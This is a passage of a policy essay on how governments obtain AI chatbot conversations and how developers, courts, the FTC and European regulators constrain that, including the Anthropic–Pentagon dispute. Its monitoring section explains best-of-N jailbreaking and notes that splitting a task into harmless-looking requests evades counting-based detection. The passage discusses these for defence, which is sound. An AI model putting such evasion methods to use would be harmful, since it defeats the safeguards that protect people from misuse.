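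Anthropic could fix much of this by adding a code for legal process now and saying that entries with that code may appear only after a gag order ends. If it waits until it needs the code, adding it to the published list could reveal that a demand has arrived, and the government might object.

Few business customers are likely to be affected, because Anthropic gets so few requests for content and sends agencies to the customer first. The customers most likely to be affected are those investigators don't want to alert.

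### Account records, memory and agents

A service can protect the contents of a conversation and still reveal who wrote it. 404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* describes a court record about an account linked to protests against a police training center in Atlanta. Although Proton encrypted the emails, it gave payment data for the account to the Swiss authorities, who passed it to the FBI. The FBI used that data to work out who was allegedly behind the account.

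A chatbot subscription leaves the same kind of trail. If the police already have the text of a chat, as they did in the Maine case through an undercover agent, the account details may be all they need. But a developer that can't search its conversations couldn't match the text to an account, so confidential computing would probably have defeated the Maine warrant.

Users also want chatbots to remember them and agents to finish long tasks. Both require storage, but it needn't be on the developer's servers. Anthropic's memory tool keeps its notes on the customer's systems, and its browser and computer tools also run there, so all three can work with zero data retention. Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, can't, because it stores transcripts until the customer deletes them. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, stores organizations' cloud sessions for six years by default unless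 a user deletes them sooner.

Encrypting an agent's memory with a key on the user's phone would help while the phone is online. An agent that works through two years of correspondence overnight needs the key when the phone is off, so the key has to be on the server too. Confidential computing could protect it there. The agent would still log in to the tax office's website and download files from Google Drive, and the tax office and Google keep their own records of that activity.

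### Orders to change the system

A developer may be unable to hand over conversations because of how its system works today, but a government can try to have that system changed. Malwarebytes' *Signal app insists it’s so private it can’t provide subpoenaed call data* recalls that the FBI insisted in 2016 that Apple create new software to get into a device. The device was an iPhone belonging to the employer of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple couldn't unlock it, and a magistrate judge ordered the company to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone slowing down the attempts or erasing its data.

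The FBI had a strong reason to want the data, since the attackers were dead and might have had accomplices. Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It refused, arguing that the law didn't let a judge force a company to weaken its own product, and that other agencies would want the software too. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the request in March 2016. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, had meanwhile refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case. No appeals court ruled on the question, so it's still open for AI developers.

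The data the FBI wanted was already on the iPhone, and new software would have revealed it. An AI developer whose chatbot has kept no past conversations is in a somewhat different position, because new software can capture only future ones.

Proton's email service received that kind of order in 2021. It didn't log users' IP addresses by default, but the Swiss authorities made it start logging them for one account belonging to French climate activists. Zero data retention could fail in the same way. Anthropic can already store data for one workspace and not another, so it would struggle to argue that an order to retain a single customer's prompts was technically burdensome. Its terms also allow storage that the law requires.

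Private Cloud Compute is harder to change secretly. Apple would have to put altered server software in the public log, and couldn't easily target one person with it. But Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the log, and a government could demand a change there. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build in a way to wiretap calls, but it exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots. Congress could remove the exemption. Britain already has a law that lets it order companies to build in access, and has used it against Apple's encrypted backups.

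### Monitoring conversations that nobody can read

A developer that can't read conversations can't easily see how people misuse its models. Its reviewers would not see threats they could refer to the police or evidence for banning a user who is planning a cyberattack.

Anthropic gives a further reason for storing 30 days of conversations with its strongest models, which is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one of 500 works is then

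1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A filter that checks each request and keeps no record of it would treat these as 500 unrelated prompts. But the developer might be able to notice the attack without the text, by counting how often each account triggers the filter. Anthropic's retained filter results already allow something like this under zero data retention. Counting won't catch a spy who divides the work into requests that all look harmless. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage as an example of a pattern that emerges only across many requests, and detecting it probably does require the content.

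Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, lets analysts study patterns across conversations without reading individual chats. Claude summarizes the conversations, leaving out identifying details, and the system groups similar conversations together. Analysts might learn that a cluster of accounts is producing the same kind of spam. This limits what Anthropic's staff see, but it doesn't protect conversations from a warrant, because Anthropic has to store them in readable form for Clio to work.

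OpenAI's proposal goes further. While fighting the newspapers' demand for 20 million chats in November 2025, the company wrote that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

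Such a system would need a way to release some conversations, and a government could then ask OpenAI to release more. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Its staff would have seen nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics warned that governments would add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. OpenAI's task is harder because there is no list of known threats to compare a new message with. Its filter would have to judge what the user meant, and every false alarm would expose a private conversation.

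Confidential computing could make it harder to widen the filter in secret. The developer would run the filter on the protected server and publish its fingerprint in the log, so users could see any change to the rules for reading their chats. Publishing the whole filter would help attackers evade it, but the developer could let a few outside auditors inspect it instead. Users could then ask the auditors whether a government was behind a change, though a gag order might keep the auditors from answering.

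## Who can hold a developer to its promise

Most chatbot users can't stop the developer from reading their conversations, so they depend on its promises. Those promises are more credible if somebody can punish the developer for breaking them. The table lists the main legal ways to do that.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | Is obeying a lawful order a complete answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
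| US law against deceptive practices | The FTC; state attorneys general under similar state laws | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually, if the company had told users that it obeys such orders |
| Contract | The customer | A binding promise, a breach and usually a loss | Usually for the disclosure, but not for withholding a notice that the law allowed |
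| Stored Communications Act | Anyone harmed by an unlawful disclosure | That the provider knowingly disclosed protected data and no exception applied | Yes, and an invalid order may be enough if the provider relied on it in good faith |
| European data protection law | Regulators, users and some nonprofits | Use or transfer of personal data without a legal basis; users must also show harm | Yes for a valid order under EU or national law, but not for an American order alone |

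### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that users lost money. But only the agency can enforce the FTC Act, so a user who discovers a broken promise can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the Act.

FTC staff published two warnings to AI companies in early 2024. Inside Global Tech's *FTC on Models as a Service* (2024) explains that, under the January warning, companies that host models and sell access to them risk enforcement action if they misrepresent how they use customers' data or omit material facts about it. The warning covered promises in promotional materials and online marketplaces as well as terms of service, according to Hunton's *FTC Reminds AI Companies to Uphold Privacy Commitments*. This matters because OpenAI addresses its warrant promise to law enforcement, which might defeat a contract claim. The FTC could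 still argue that OpenAI published the promise where users would see it and rely on it.

The February warning was about companies quietly changing their terms. FTC staff wrote that a company may break the law if it loosens its data practices and tells users only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its policy. They cited Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had changed its policy to let it share customers' data without telling them. They also cited a genetic testing company that the FTC accused of something similar in 2023.

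Gateway gave up only the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the data, and the genetic testing company paid only $75,000. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation, as in the OkCupid case. It can fine a company that breaks an earlier settlement, and Facebook paid $5 billion for doing so in 2019. The agency can also order a company to destroy what it built with the data. IAPP's *Consumer protection in the age of AI* gives the example of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had to delete facial recognition images and algorithms. Losing a model trained on misused chats could hurt a developer more than most fines, but the police would still have any conversations they had obtained.

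Anthropic's August 2025 change to its training terms would probably pass the February test, since the company announced it and let users refuse. OpenAI's looser standard for police referrals looks more vulnerable, because OpenAI explained it in a letter to a Canadian minister, and the letter doesn't mention telling users. Still, the FTC would have to argue that OpenAI wronged its users by reporting more potentially violent people to the police, and a government agency seems unlikely to bring that case.

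### When the enforcer is also a government

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes them as more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards, and the companies' privacy policies. It confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

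Neither account mentions a demand for user conversations, so the FTC probably wasn't seeking them in bulk. The evidence is limited, though, because the description of the demands comes from one unnamed person and a short news story can leave out much of a 50-page document. Internal reports on a safety incident might also quote the chats involved.

The FTC could have a good reason to ask for conversations. To check whether OpenAI erases deleted chats, for example, it might need to look at what remains on OpenAI's servers. The FTC is a civil agency and can't get a search warrant, so OpenAI could refuse by citing its promise to require "a valid warrant or equivalent". If the FTC did get the chats, federal law would let it share them with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential, so an investigation meant to protect users' privacy could give prosecutors new evidence.

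The FTC also isn't far removed from the rest of the administration. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning to investors about "disproportionate regulatory action". Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that the demands appear to bear out this warning. The demands are only weak evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out, because it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

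Users also have reason to worry that a developer hoping to settle with one agency may not want to annoy another by refusing its request for data.

State attorneys general are more independent of Washington, and some can seek fines for a first violation. California's can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety in June 2026 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In October, a group of attorneys general sued it for allegedly misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. But states also have police forces that want users' chats. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI said it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases.

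### Contract claims

Two airline cases from the early 2000s show why users rarely win contract claims over privacy promises. JetBlue gave about five million passenger records to a company working for the US Army, although its privacy policy promised not to share personal information with third parties. Passengers sued, but in 2005 a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed their contract claim because they hadn't shown any economic loss, and loss of privacy didn't count as one. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger data to NASA, a judge in Minnesota held in 2004 that the airline's privacy statement wasn't a contract, and noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read it.

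A ChatGPT user would face the same problems and others. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms sent most American users' disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions. They also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's last 12 months of payments, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than many lawyers charge for an hour.

The terms also let the developer obey legal process, and a court wouldn't enforce a promise to defy a valid warrant. A user has a better claim if the developer breaks a promise to notify them. If OpenAI could lawfully have warned a user and didn't, the warrant that required the disclosure wouldn't excuse the failure to warn. Even then, the user would have to show what the warning would have changed. A user who could have persuaded a judge to narrow the warrant might have a claim, but such cases are probably rare.

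Business customers can negotiate higher caps, or threaten to take their spending elsewhere, which is quicker than suing.

### Suits under the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act gives users a stronger claim if it covers AI developers. Anyone "aggrieved" by a knowing violation can sue for actual damages and any profits the violator made, with a minimum of $1,000. That could include people who have no contract with the developer, such as an accountant whose letters an AI agent stored. The court can also make the developer pay the plaintiff's legal fees and, if the violation was willful, punitive damages. But at least one federal appeals court requires plaintiffs to prove some actual damage before they can collect the $1,000 minimum.

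The Act's minimum does little to deter small violations, but it gives developers much more reason to fear a lawsuit over bulk disclosure. If OpenAI had unlawfully disclosed content from all 84 accounts in its report for late 2025, it would have owed at least $84,000. For the chats of a million users, it would have owed at least $1 billion.

The Act's good-faith defense is a serious obstacle. A provider has a complete defense if it relied in good faith on a warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or statute. In *Sams v. Yahoo!* (2013), a woman argued that Yahoo had obeyed subpoenas from Georgia that weren't valid in California. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Yahoo because the subpoenas looked valid and nothing had alerted the company to a problem. A provider loses this defense if it actually knew the demand was invalid.

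This rule rewards developers for not examining government demands closely. A user has a case if OpenAI's lawyers study a subpoena, conclude that it's unlawful and comply anyway, but probably has none if they barely read it, unless the defect was obvious.

Even a strong lawsuit can fail if Congress steps in. In 2006 EFF sued AT&T for allegedly giving the NSA access to customers' communications without warrants. Congress granted phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, and the courts then dismissed the case.

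### European fines

European regulators can act without waiting for a leak about a particular user. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could demand it. The regulator didn't have to show that any agency had read a particular person's messages. This avoids the secrecy that makes most American claims so difficult, because a company can't easily hide where it sends its data, even when a gag order keeps it from revealing a disclosure.

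Individual users can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, but they have to show some harm, and awards can be small. In January 2025 an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because it had caused his IP address to reach Meta in the United States.

A developer that hands over Lena's conversation under a valid German order has a defense to such claims, but an American warrant alone is not a defense.

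### Companies that slow the government down

Since few users can sue successfully, much depends on whether developers want to resist government requests. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls technology companies "surveillance intermediaries" because the government needs their cooperation to reach most people's data. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, he argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They insist on formal procedure, go to court, lobby for tighter laws, and design products that are harder to search. Google responded to geofence warrants with legal objections and a product redesign.

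An intermediary can help users without winning in court. If OpenAI sends back a vague warrant, the police may return with a narrower one or give up. OpenAI still receives few enough content requests that its lawyers can easily read each one. Pfefferkorn points out that many of the AI companies' lawyers used to work at Google, so they should remember how quickly geofence warrants multiplied.

But a company's discretion can also help the government. According to *Developments in the Law* (2018), intermediaries can decide how easily law enforcement gets information. Yahoo used that power to resist the government in 2008, but reportedly used it to cooperate in 2015. Rozenshtein was also writing about companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which earned most of their money from consumers and advertisers. AI developers sell to consumers too, but some also compete for large military contracts.

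### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a government can do to a developer that refuses a request. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about access to users' conversations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

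US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits because it can't see what the Pentagon types. Ordinary Claude users don't have this kind of protection from Anthropic.

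In September 2025, Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

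Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. That threatened far more of the company's income than losing one $200 million agreement would have.

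On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract draft, saying "we are very close here". But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so a government can lawfully switch suppliers when a developer displeases it, provided it doesn't also punish the company for its speech.

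An appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more favorable to the government in a separate case about a second designation, made under a different law. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

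Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

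The government also has leverage over Anthropic's foreign business. Condon reports that in June 2026 the administration, citing national security, directed the company to cut off users abroad from two of its models. A developer that needs the government's permission to sell its best models has another reason to stay on good terms with the officials who want its data.

Users put the opposite pressure on developers. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies will find this signal hard to ignore.

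The signal was real but may have been brief. 9to5Mac described Claude's lead as brief, and a few days of downloads don't show how many people switched for good. Users could react only because the dispute was public. If the government demanded chats under a gag order, users wouldn't know which companies had refused. A developer could then lose government business by resisting without gaining any customers.

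### Proposed remedies

Limits on gag orders would help most of the other remedies work, because users can't sue or complain about a disclosure they never hear of. The House of Representatives passed versions of the NDO Fairness Act in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate passed neither. The 2023 version would have limited most gag orders to 90 days at a time and required judges to explain in writing why each was necessary. Investigators could have asked for extensions, so the bill wouldn't have forced them to alert a suspect in the middle of a long case. It dealt with criminal investigations and would have left national security secrecy mostly unchanged.

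Congress could also require a warrant for all AI conversations, as Pell and Salgado propose for content in general. In 2016, the House voted 419–0 for a bill that would have done this for email, but it died in the Senate. Part of the opposition came from civil regulators, mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission, who objected that they can't get warrants. Their objection was reasonable, since a fraudster can delete emails or refuse to hand them over, leaving the provider as the only source.

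For chatbots, the new law should explicitly cover prompts, responses and the contents of agent traces, even if the developer trains on them. That would settle the arguments about "electronic storage" and outdated definitions. It would also weaken the good-faith defense, because no developer could plausibly think a subpoena was enough to get a conversation. It wouldn't affect police referrals, and a warrant rule for criminal cases wouldn't by itself change foreign intelligence law.

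Outside auditors could check what transparency reports leave out. OpenAI disclosed content 62 times in the second half of 2025, few enough that an auditor could read every file and count how many contained a valid warrant. The auditor could also test whether deleted chats were gone after 30 days. Neither check requires new technology, but the auditor would need clearance, and perhaps a change in the law, to see demands under gag orders.

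The record of such audits is mixed. The FTC's 2012 settlement with Facebook required regular outside assessments of the company's privacy program. The accounting firm PwC found the program effective for a period ending in February 2017, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook had chosen and paid PwC, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor.

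Secrecy is harder to fix. Through the Global Network Initiative, Google, Microsoft and other companies let independent assessors review how they handle government demands. EFF helped found the group but left in October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, because the companies weren't free to tell other members about the surveillance orders they received. Secrecy rules could also stop an AI developer from telling its auditor about Section 702 directives, even if the auditor could verify every ordinary warrant.
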